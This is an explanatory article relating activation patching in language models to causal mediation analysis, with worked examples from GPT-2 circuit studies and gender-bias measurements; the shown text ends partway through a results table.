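# Activation patching between clean and corrupted prompts as natural direct and indirect effects

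## Activation patching and mediation analysis: the background

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the output of one internal component with its value from a different input, and measures how the network's final output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into computations that people can follow. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls it a primary tool of that field. Activation patching is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

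Causal mediation analysis is older than activation patching and comes from statistics and epidemiology. It divides the effect of a treatment on an outcome into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland worked out a version of this division in 1992, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it a general definition in 2001. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between the prompt and the prediction.

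Before this, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, researchers had relied heavily on probing classifiers, small models trained to predict some property of the text from a network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers can find that out by intervening on the state.

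### The transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, and from then on each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream.

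A stack of layers updates this stream. Each layer has an attention part, made of several heads that work in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Heads move information between positions, only from earlier to later ones. Heads and MLPs both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back into it. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard normalisation turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

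An activation is the value that a component produces at a given position on a given prompt. Unlike the network's weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the prompt. GPT-2 small, the model used in most of the experiments below, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

Because a head adds to the stream without replacing what was there, earlier information can also reach later layers without passing through the head. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that every component therefore has a bypass, a set of routes from input to output that go around it. For a head, the bypass includes the other heads in its own layer.

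### One patching experiment

To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair this prompt with "The Louvre is in", which changes only the landmark. When the components under test are MLP layers, the experiment goes as follows.

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in", the source prompt, and store the output of each MLP layer.
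2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", the destination prompt. When the computation reaches the chosen MLP layer, overwrite its output with the stored one.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream.
4. Compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" with those from an ordinary run on the destination prompt.
5. Repeat for the next MLP layer.

The patched output usually falls between the model's unpatched outputs for the two prompts. If patching one layer makes "Paris" much more likely and patching another has no effect, the first layer's output depended on the landmark in a way that affected the answer. Activations upstream of the patch and on paths that bypass it still come from the Colosseum prompt, while the patched component's output comes from the Louvre prompt. Later layers respond to this mixture.

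Patching one position at a time requires the two prompts to line up token for token, so Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replace key words only with similar ones of equal token length.

Lincroft and colleagues took the residual stream at layer 20, at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and patched it into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". When they decoded the same state directly into vocabulary, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. Patching showed that the state was enough to change the city in the answer, which decoding alone could not have shown.

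Most experiments label the two prompts. The clean prompt shows the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version that does not. Patching can then go in either direction:

| Name | Activation comes from | Run it goes into | What the researcher looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | clean prompt | corrupted prompt | patches that restore the behaviour |
| Noising | corrupted prompt | clean prompt | patches that break the behaviour |

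If the behaviour being studied is the answer "Rome", the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the five steps above describe noising. Zhang and Nanda define activation patching in the opposite direction, with a clean run, a corrupted run, and a second corrupted run that restores one clean activation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that noising is now the default for measuring how much a component matters.

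The literature often abbreviates denoising to "clean → corrupted". The arrow runs from source to destination, so a clean activation goes into a run on the corrupted prompt. People sometimes misread it as "start with the clean run, then corrupt it", which is the reverse experiment. "Source" and "destination" are also used, in an unrelated sense, for the positions an attention head moves information from and to.

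The choice of patching direction matters because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, the two directions can give very different results. The definitions of mediation analysis explain the difference.

### The indirect object task

Many of the results discussed later come from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model receives "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject, and his name occurs twice. A simple rule that gives the answer is to collect the names, discard the repeated one, and output the one that remains.

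Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this, using sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main output measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. A difference in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because many other tokens can follow "to". The logit difference compares only the two names, so those tokens don't affect it.

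Researchers corrupt IOI prompts in several ways. Zhang and Nanda change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names in the three slots, so no name repeats and the sentence no longer has a single right answer.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads, in seven groups. Four of the groups will come up again:

- Duplicate Token heads respond to the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
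- S-Inhibition heads ("S" for subject) use that signal to turn later heads' attention away from "John".
- Name Mover heads, near the end of the network, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Backup Name Mover heads normally do little of this copying, but take it over when a researcher disables the regular Name Movers.

The backup heads are hard to assess with any method that scores components one at a time, because their contribution depends on what other heads are doing.

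### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the standard illustration of mediation. A drug treats a disease but gives some patients a headache. Those patients tend to take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease or may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. The drug is the treatment, aspirin is the mediator and recovery is the outcome.

The total effect is the difference in recovery between taking the drug and not taking it, when patients use aspirin as they normally would. Someone needs this number to decide whether to offer the drug to patients who will keep their usual aspirin habits. It does not separate the drug's effect from the aspirin's.

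To isolate the drug's direct effect, one changes the drug and holds aspirin intake fixed. The controlled direct effect compares treatment with no treatment when every patient takes the same specified dose of aspirin, and it can differ from dose to dose. The natural direct effect makes the same comparison while each patient's aspirin intake stays at the level they would have chosen untreated.

Pearl distinguishes controlled from natural direct effects with the example of a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated with a drug that works only when aspirin is present. If a doctor fixes the patient's aspirin at an effective dose, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is positive. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin at the level the patient would take if untreated, which is none, and the drug does nothing without aspirin.

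Some ordinary questions require the natural version, although it can look like the more contrived of the two. Suppose the manufacturer finds a way to remove the headache and wants to know whether the drug will still work. Patients will still take different amounts of aspirin for other reasons, so no single dose describes them all. The manufacturer needs to know the drug's effect when each patient takes as much aspirin as they would without the drug. Removing the side effect blocks the causal path from drug to aspirin without setting aspirin intake itself.

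The indirect effect has only a natural version, because no variable can be held constant to block the direct route while aspirin still responds to the drug. Holding aspirin constant blocks the route through aspirin and leaves the direct route open, while holding the drug constant blocks both.

Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, reject defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus a controlled direct effect, because the controlled direct effect can vary with the value at which the mediator is fixed, even when the treatment has no influence on the mediator. Suppose a drug doesn't change aspirin use but works only in people who take aspirin. If some patients take aspirin anyway, the total effect is positive, while the controlled direct effect at zero aspirin is zero. Under this definition, the whole benefit would count as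 an indirect effect through aspirin, even though the drug doesn't affect aspirin use.

In Pearl's definition, the patient does not get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment. This avoids the problem because any change in recovery then comes from the aspirin that the treatment would have led them to take.

If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, then for the patient who takes aspirin only when treated, the natural indirect effect is zero. The natural direct effect is also zero. Yet treatment cures this patient, because the cure needs both the drug and aspirin, and the patient takes both when treated. Natural direct and indirect effects therefore need not add up to the total effect, and here they sum to zero even though the total effect is a cure.

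This framework carries over closely to networks, where the treatment is the switch from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, the mediator is the component under study, and the outcome is a measure such as the logit difference. Vig and colleagues make the same comparison, replacing aspirin with a neuron that is influenced by the input and influences the output. Withholding the drug but giving the patient the aspirin they would have taken with it corresponds to denoising, in which the network runs on the corrupted prompt but receives one clean activation. Measuring a controlled direct effect would instead mean fixing the component at one arbitrary value, such as zero, under both prompts.

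### Estimating natural effects in people and in networks

Natural direct and indirect effects posed an early problem in medicine because both require knowing how much aspirin a patient would have taken under the condition the patient was not in. A doctor can record a patient's aspirin intake with treatment or without it, but not both, because a patient who has been treated can no longer be observed untreated.

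Randomising both the drug and the aspirin may not reveal how many patients would recover if everyone took the drug but kept to their untreated aspirin habits. Suppose very large trials establish that half of all patients take aspirin when untreated, that the drug with aspirin cures half of all patients, and that the drug without aspirin cures nobody. Half would recover if the habitual aspirin takers are exactly the people the combination cures, but none would if they are exactly the other people. No sample size is large enough to distinguish these cases, because we never observe both an untreated habit and a treated response in the same patient. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, give general bounds for yes-or-no variables, which yield the same range of zero to one half for these numbers.

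Analysts usually get a single figure by assuming cross-world independence. This means, roughly, that a person's mediator value without treatment carries no information about how that person would respond to treatment at any fixed level of the mediator. In the example, this assumption gives one quarter. No ordinary trial can check it, because it relates one person's behaviour in two situations that cannot both occur.

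It can also fail in ways that are hard to detect. Andrews and Didelez imagine a study of knee replacement, with walking speed as the mediator and quality of life as the outcome. A gene slows walking in people who keep their natural knee and worsens scarring in people who have the operation. Surgery removes the gene's influence on walking, so data from people who have had the operation show no sign of a problem. But a patient's walking speed without surgery predicts how much scarring would reduce the benefits of surgery, which biases the usual estimate.

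Measuring natural effects directly would require a crossover trial without carryover, in which researchers observe a person under treatment, return every condition to what it was before, and observe the same person without treatment. Robins and Greenland described this requirement in 1992, and such a trial is rarely possible. Pearl's *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014) describes the obstacle in a footnote as having "no way to rerun history". By his account, researchers neglected natural effects for nine years after the 1992 paper, until his 2001 paper gave untestable conditions under which ordinary data are enough to estimate them.

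A researcher can run a crossover trial on a network without carryover, because the weights stay fixed between runs and the researcher can clear all activations before the next prompt. Vig and colleagues contrast this with what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference, that nobody can observe the same unit under two different interventions. In their drug example, they can observe only one outcome per patient, whereas in their language-model experiments they can compute as many outcomes per sentence as they want.

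The hybrid case is no harder than the others. For a corrupted IOI prompt, a Name Mover head's output on the clean prompt corresponds to the amount of aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. The researcher runs the clean prompt, stores that output vector, inserts it into the corrupted run and reads off the logits. This gives the natural effect for that pair of sentences directly, without assuming independence across worlds.

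## Four forward passes and the effects they define

Patching experiments measure effects as differences between the outputs of forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the network from prompt to logits. Let M be the mediator, the component or set of components whose activation the researcher patches. Y(p, M(q)) is the output when the network runs on prompt p while M has the value it takes on prompt q. This output is a single number, such as the logit difference. The clean and corrupted prompts give four combinations of p and q, shown here with invented logit differences.

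| Pass | Prompt | Value of M | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | Y(clean) | 3.0 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | Y(corrupted) | −1.0 |
| Denoised | corrupted | clean | Y(corrupted, M(clean)) | 0.5 |
| Noised | clean | corrupted | Y(clean, M(corrupted)) | 1.0 |

In this example, the model scores the right name 3.0 higher than the wrong name on the clean prompt and 1.0 lower on the corrupted prompt. Both patched runs give differences between these two values.

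Y(clean) is short for Y(clean, M(clean)), because in an ordinary run M already has the value that the prompt gives it. For patients, the same equality is an assumption, which Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) call composition in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*. For a network, a researcher can check the equality by copying M's activation from the clean run back into the clean run, and if the output changes, the code has a bug.

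### The effects

| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(clean) − Y(corrupted) | 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(corrupted, M(clean)) − Y(corrupted) | 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(clean) − Y(clean, M(corrupted)) | 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(clean, M(corrupted)) − Y(corrupted) | 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0 |
| Total direct effect | Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, M(clean)) | 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
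| Interaction | total indirect effect − pure indirect effect | 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 |

Each effect compares two runs. An indirect effect fixes the prompt and changes the value of M, while a direct effect fixes M and changes the prompt. The words "pure" and "total" indicate the level at which the prompt or M is fixed. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* sets out these terms for a treatment that is either absent or present, with "pure" for the untreated level and "total" for the treated level. Here the corrupted prompt corresponds to no treatment, so the pure indirect effect fixes the prompt as the corrupted one, and the pure direct effect fixes M at its value from the corrupted prompt. The total indirect effect fixes the prompt as the clean one, and the total direct effect fixes M at its clean value.

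"Total effect" and "total indirect effect" are easy to confuse because both contain the word "total". Of the two, only the total indirect effect involves patching and depends on which mediator the researcher picks.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the pure indirect effect is the effect carried by paths through M when every edge that bypasses M keeps its corrupted value, which justifies the word "pure". In the denoised run, only M's output brings clean information into the rest of the network.

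### Splitting the total effect

On a number line, the corrupted output is at −1.0 and the clean output is at 3.0, and the total effect is the distance between them. The noised output, at 1.0, splits that distance into a pure direct effect of 2.0 below it and a total indirect effect of 2.0 above it. The denoised output, at 0.5, splits the same distance into a pure indirect effect of 1.5 below it and a total direct effect of 2.5 above it.

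The algebra consists of adding and subtracting one patched output. With the noised run:

Total effect = [Y(clean) − Y(clean, M(corrupted))] + [Y(clean, M(corrupted)) − Y(corrupted)]
= total indirect effect + pure direct effect
= 2.0 + 2.0

With the denoised run:

Total effect = [Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, M(clean))] + [Y(corrupted, M(clean)) − Y(corrupted)]
= total direct effect + pure indirect effect
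= 2.5 + 1.5

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, give both splits and trace them to the 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland. Each split pairs a pure effect with a total one. Two pure effects generally fall short of the total effect or overshoot it, and the interaction is the difference. Since the total indirect effect equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction, substituting into the first split gives:

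Total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + interaction
= 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5

*A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) introduced this version to epidemiology. Comparing the two splits also shows that the total direct effect exceeds the pure direct effect by the same interaction, here 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5.

These identities hold for any network, any mediator and any numerical output, because they are arithmetic on four numbers. They hold even if a patched output falls outside the interval between the clean and corrupted outputs, in which case one of the two pieces is negative. For instance, a head that pushes the model toward the wrong name can have a negative indirect effect, and the direct effect is then larger than the total effect.

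Because the total effect can be split in two valid ways, there are two answers to what fraction of it bypasses the mediator. Robins and colleagues imagine a trial in which people who stop smoking have fewer heart attacks and less hypertension, and a reader who wants to know what fraction of the benefit bypasses hypertension. In the numerical example, the fraction of the total effect that bypasses M is 50% by the pure direct effect and 62.5% by the total direct effect, which leaves 50% or 37.5% passing through M. A report that "half the effect passes through this head" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which indirect effect it used.

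The gap between these answers is the interaction, and measuring it requires both patched runs. Noising alone gives the total indirect and pure direct effects, while denoising alone gives the pure indirect and total direct effects. Each pair always adds up to the total effect, so neither reveals the interaction. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, noising each head separately takes 146 passes per pair of prompts, including the two unpatched ones. Measuring every head's interaction as well takes 144 more.

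### What the interaction measures

Written out in full, the interaction is

Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, M(clean)) − Y(clean, M(corrupted)) + Y(corrupted)

or 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 + (−1.0) = 0.5. It is a difference between two differences. Switching M from corrupted to clean raises the output by 2.0 when the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt, and by 1.5 when the rest runs on the corrupted prompt. The interaction is zero when M's contribution is the same in both settings, which need not happen in a transformer because later layers combine M's output with everything else nonlinearly.

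Only the drug and aspirin together cure Pearl's patient, so the whole effect of treatment is interaction. If a cure scores 1 and no cure scores 0, treatment with its usual aspirin gives 1, and the other three combinations give 0. Both pure effects are therefore 0, while both total effects and the interaction are 1. The natural effects sum to 0 for this patient because they leave out the interaction. Adding the two total effects gives 2 because each counts the whole cure.

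Ikram and VanderWeele use medical cases to separate interaction from pure mediation. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation recedes once the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues. Giving someone the inflammation without the reflux, the equivalent of denoising, would therefore produce no cancer, and the effect is entirely interaction. Heavy radiation permanently damages the gonads, and the damage causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues, so the entire effect is the pure indirect effect. In both cases the exposure acts only through the mediator, but the cases differ in whether the mediator, once present, still needs the exposure to cause the outcome.

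Epidemiologists usually credit the interaction to the indirect effect because it disappears unless the treatment changes the mediator. That argument is weaker for networks because, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues show, the interaction also disappears if changing the prompt leaves the bypass unaffected. One could therefore credit it to the direct effect for the same reason. The interaction comes from M and the bypass together, so it is sensible to report it separately.

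Ikram and VanderWeele call this quantity the mediated interaction, to distinguish it from the reference interaction. They split the pure direct effect into the treatment's effect when the mediator is absent and the reference interaction, which arises because some people have the mediator even without treatment. This split requires a level of the mediator that counts as absence, such as taking no aspirin. An attention head has no obvious level of that kind, because a vector of zeros is a particular activation that later layers may never have received. The four passes in the table don't need one, because they use only values that M takes on one of the two prompts. From here on, "interaction" means the mediated interaction.

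### Choosing the reference prompt

Pearl measures the natural effects relative to a reference value of the treatment, which is no treatment in the drug example. He keeps the mediator at its reference value for the natural direct effect, and the treatment at its reference value for the natural indirect effect.

With the corrupted prompt as the reference, Pearl's natural direct effect is Y(clean, M(corrupted)) − Y(corrupted), the pure direct effect of 2.0. The first term is the output of the noised run. Researchers usually noise a component to find out how much it matters, which they measure by subtracting the noised output from the clean output to get the total indirect effect. Subtracting the corrupted output from the same noised output gives the natural direct effect. In the drug example, the noised run corresponds to a patient who receives the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they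 would have taken without it.

With the same reference, the natural indirect effect uses the denoised run and equals the pure indirect effect, 1.5.

Now let the clean prompt be the reference, so that each effect describes a change from clean to corrupted. The two patched runs swap roles:

| Quantity | Corrupted prompt as reference | Clean prompt as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Total change | clean − corrupted = 4.0 | corrupted − clean = −4.0 |
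| Natural direct effect | noised − corrupted = 2.0 | denoised − clean = −2.5 |
| Natural indirect effect | denoised − corrupted = 1.5 | noised − clean = −2.0 |
| Total change minus both natural effects | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Exchanging the labels "clean" and "corrupted" changes both the size and the sign of the natural effects. The interaction in the last row stays the same, because the exchange only swaps the first term of its formula with the last and the two middle terms with each other. Recording losses as positive numbers does reverse the sign of the interaction, because it reverses the sign of the output. The losses are then 2.5 and 2.0 out of a total of 4.0, and subtracting them from the total gives −0.5.

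Pearl proved the general relation between the two references in 2001. The total effect equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change, here 1.5 − (−2.5) = 4.0. It also equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, 2.0 − (−2.0) = 4.0. In a linear system, the total effect is the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects, because reversing a change only flips the sign of its effects.

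In medicine the untreated state is usually the obvious reference, but other subjects have no such default. Pearl's example of sex discrimination in hiring takes men as the reference. The direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as they treat women's, and the indirect effect is the change if men had women's qualifications. One could equally take women as the reference. The two choices ask about different people under different hypothetical policies, so there is no reason to expect the effects to be equal in size and opposite in sign.

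Whether the corrupted prompt is a natural choice for the untreated state depends on the pair of prompts. When the corrupted IOI prompt contains three unrelated names, it does not elicit the behaviour under study, so it is reasonable to treat it as the untreated state. When the corruption only changes the second "John" to "Mary", both prompts are proper instances of the task with opposite right answers, and the clean prompt is simply the one the researcher started with.

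In that symmetric case, averaging can cancel the interaction. Suppose a dataset contains the example pair in both orders, and the output is always the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Reversing the pair swaps the clean and corrupted prompts and flips the sign of every output. The reversed pair has a clean output of 1.0, a corrupted output of −3.0, a denoised output of −1.0 and a noised output of −0.5. Its pure indirect effect is 2.0, its total indirect effect is 1.5 and its interaction is −0.5. Averaged over the two orders, both indirect effects are 1.75 and the interaction is zero, although it is nonzero for each pair. The identities still hold after averaging, but an average interaction of zero does not mean that M acts independently of the rest of the network on any particular pair.

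### Two quantities under the name "natural indirect effect"

Robins and colleagues note that their pure direct effect is the one Pearl calls natural, so the direct effects cause little confusion. The literature is less clear about indirect effects, because "natural indirect effect" can mean either the 1.5 or the 2.0 in the example.

With the corrupted prompt as reference, Pearl's natural indirect effect is 1.5, which Robins and Greenland, and later VanderWeele, call the pure indirect effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use NIE for Y(clean) − Y(clean, M(corrupted)), which is the total indirect effect, 2.0. They acknowledge the difference from Pearl in a footnote, attribute their usage to VanderWeele, and adopt it because noising is the more common procedure. Their equation NIE = PIE + INT therefore means that the total indirect effect equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. Under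 Pearl's definition with the corrupted prompt as reference, the equation would be false whenever the interaction is not zero.

| Quantity | Value | Pearl, corrupted prompt as reference | Pearl, clean prompt as reference | Vaidvanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure indirect effect | 1.5 | natural indirect effect | no separate name | PIE |
| Total indirect effect | 2.0 | total effect − natural direct effect | natural indirect effect, sign reversed | NIE |
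| Pure direct effect | 2.0 | natural direct effect | no separate name | PDE |
| Total direct effect | 2.5 | no separate name | natural direct effect, sign reversed | PDE + INT |

Pearl argued against the second usage in 2014. Some statisticians had defined the natural indirect effect as the total effect minus the natural direct effect, so that the direct and indirect effects sum to the total by construction. Pearl objected that this quantity is redundant, since it follows from the other two, and that it does not describe the same direction of change as they do. The example illustrates the second objection. The pure direct effect of 2.0 starts from the corrupted run and adds clean information through the bypass, while the total indirect effect of 2.0 starts from the clean run and removes clean information from M, with the sign reversed.

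Pearl's objection is a good reason to keep the names separate, but not to avoid the quantity. Pearl uses the same subtraction in the 2014 paper for the part of the response that is "owed to mediation", in contrast to the part that mediation explains. The redundancy objection is also weaker when a noised run measures the quantity directly. And the table shows that the total indirect effect is one of Pearl's natural effects, up to sign, once the clean prompt is the reference. The two usages differ in their starting point, which a paper can state in a few words.

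Vig and colleagues follow Pearl and take the unedited sentence as the reference. In any other paper, a reader can tell from the formula what "NIE" means. It is the total indirect effect or its negative if the patched run uses the clean prompt, and the pure indirect effect if the patched run uses the corrupted prompt.

### Two meanings of "direct effect"

Research on circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a task, uses "direct effect" in a different sense. In mediation analysis, the cause is the change of prompt, and the direct effect is the part of its effect on the output that doesn't pass through M. In circuit research, the cause is usually a component such as a head, and the direct effect is the part of its contribution to the logits that doesn't pass through other heads.

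Wang and colleagues measured this second kind of direct effect with a technique they named path patching. They ran GPT-2 small on an IOI prompt and replaced one head's activation with its activation from the prompt with three unrelated names, but only along routes from that head to the logits that avoid all other heads. Routes through MLPs still counted as direct. They recorded the change in the logit difference and repeated this for each head at the final position.

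Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching three of them sharply lowered the logit difference, and Wang and colleagues called these the Name Movers. Patching two others, the Negative Name Mover heads, raised it, because these heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues found the S-Inhibition heads in a second search, where they patched the paths from earlier heads to the Name Movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Because S-Inhibition heads work through the Name Movers, a search for direct effects on the logits can miss them.

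Circuit analysis and mediation analysis use "direct effect" differently. In mediation analysis, everything a head passes on to the output, by any route, is part of the prompt's indirect effect through that head. A head's direct effect in the circuit sense is therefore one portion of that indirect effect. Suppose M in the numerical example is a single head, and a fifth run noises only its direct routes to the logits, lowering the output from 3.0 to 2.4. The head's own direct effect is 0.6, and the remaining 1.4 of the total indirect effect depends on how later heads respond to it. The prompt's direct effect around the head is 2.0 in the pure version and 2.5 in the total version, so "the direct effect for this head" could reasonably mean 0.6, 2.0 or 2.5.

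The meaning of "total effect" also varies. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studies how Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, answers multiple-choice questions, and compares the direct and total effects of 45 attention heads and MLPs. There, a component's total effect is the net change in the correct answer's logit when that component is patched, including effects through all later components. In mediation terms, this is an indirect effect of the prompt, with the component as mediator.

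The Chinchilla results also show that a component's direct effect can differ greatly from its total effect. The 45 components had the largest direct effects in the model, and together those effects recovered almost all of its performance, but they correlated only loosely with the components' total effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Head 18 in layer 24 had an unusually large total effect, most of which reached the answer through a group of later heads that identify the correct letter.

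## The 2020 study of gender bias in GPT-2

In 2020, Vig and colleagues became the first to measure natural direct and indirect effects inside a language model. Zhao and Hastie had applied mediation analysis to simpler black-box models in 2019, but measured only total and controlled direct effects. Vig and colleagues chose gender bias as their test case because earlier work suggested that language models represent gender in specific components. They mainly studied GPT-2, in five versions with 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters.

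### The bias measure and a worked example

A model given "The nurse said that" may continue with "she" or "he". Nothing in the sentence settles the nurse's gender, so a strong preference for "she" reflects a stereotype. Vig and colleagues measure the preference as a ratio:

y = p(anti-stereotypical word) / p(stereotypical word)

For a nurse, the ratio is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", and for a doctor it is the inverse. A value below 1 means the model gives the stereotypical pronoun a higher probability, and a value of 1 means it gives both pronouns the same probability.

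The treatment is an edit that replaces the profession with a word that does settle the gender, against the stereotype. "Nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". In their worked example, GPT-2 gives these probabilities:

| Prompt | p(he) | p(she) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect is the proportional change in y:

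Total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The edit makes the ratio about 94 times as large. Subtracting 1 means that an edit with no influence has an effect of zero.

Pearl's definitions use plain differences, but Vig and colleagues divide by the original output because the ratio varies so much between sentences. With "man" as the subject, "he" is from 3 to 55 times as likely as "she", depending on the rest of the prompt. But dividing makes the result very sensitive to a small denominator. If GPT-2 gave "he" half as much probability after "The nurse said that", the total effect would double, even though nothing had changed in the edited sentence.

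A large total effect also does not prove that a model encodes a stereotype. Suppose a model gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", so that y was 1, but gave a ratio of 13.1 after "man". Its total effect would be 12.1 only because "he" is the right pronoun for a man.

### The direct and indirect effects

Writing "original" for the nurse sentence and "edited" for the man sentence, the study's two natural effects are:

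Natural direct effect = average of [Y(edited, M(original)) / Y(original) − 1]

Natural indirect effect = average of [Y(original, M(edited)) / Y(original) − 1]

For the direct effect, the model runs on "The man said that" while the mediator M keeps its value from "The nurse said that". For the indirect effect, the model runs on the nurse sentence while M takes its value from the man sentence.

As an invented example for one mediator M, suppose the first of these runs gives a ratio of 12.6 and the second gives 0.28. The direct effect is then 12.6 / 0.14 − 1 = 89. The indirect effect is 0.28 / 0.14 − 1 = 1, which means that patching M alone doubles the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28.

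Both formulas measure a change from the original sentence, so apart from the division they are Pearl's effects with the original prompt as the reference. Whether the indirect effect counts as noising or denoising depends on which sentence a researcher labels clean. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, turned the nurse example into a standard test for circuit research. They label "The nurse said that" as clean, because the biased completion is the behaviour they want to explain, and the version with "man" as corrupted. Someone studying how a model gets from "man" to "he" would use the opposite labels. The patched runs and the numbers stay the same, but their names change:

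| Patched run | Nurse sentence labelled clean | Man sentence labelled clean |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse sentence with M from the man sentence | noising: total indirect effect, sign reversed | denoising: pure indirect effect |
| Man sentence with M from the nurse sentence | denoising: total direct effect, sign reversed | noising: pure direct effect |

In all four cells, the effect is also divided by the output on the nurse sentence.

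### Neurons at the profession word

The first of the study's two designs treats neurons as mediators. A neuron here is one entry in the vector that represents a word at a given layer, so the neurons of one layer together make up the residual stream at that word. In many later papers, the term refers only to units inside an MLP. The patch changes neurons only at the profession word.

The sentences come from 17 templates, such as "The ___ said that" and "The ___ was promoted because". Vig and colleagues filled each template with 169 professions, which gave 2,873 examples. They kept only professions that GPT-2 encodes as a single token. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "nun" and "waiter", from the total effects.

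Because the two prompts differ only in that one word, patching all the neurons at that word's position in every layer, including the initial word embedding, exactly reproduces the run on the edited sentence. By construction, the indirect effect of all neurons together equals the total effect, and the direct effect is zero.

### Attention from the pronoun

The second design uses Winobias and Winogender, two collections of sentences that test whether a system relies on stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer, so the bias measure is the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring". For continuations of several tokens, the measure uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

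The edit changes "she" to "he". If a model associates nurses with women and farmers with men, the edit should make "was screaming" more likely.

The mediators are a head's attention weights, which determine how much it draws from each word in the sentence. Vig and colleagues looked at attention from the final pronoun. Patching these weights makes the head attend as it would if the pronoun were "he", but the information it collects still comes from the run with "she". Patching a head's output, which is more common now, replaces both the weights and the information. Even patching the attention weights of all heads at once does not fully reproduce the effect of changing the pronoun, because the input still contains "she", so a direct effect can remain.

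These datasets are much smaller. Only 160 examples from the main Winobias set and 44 from Winogender fit the format. The headline results exclude examples with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of the positive ones. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of the 160 Winobias examples and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The results therefore cover only sentences on which the model already shows the bias, and the size of the effects is weak evidence of how biased it is on Winobias as a whole.

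### Total effects

| Model | Parameters | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117M | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 82M | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
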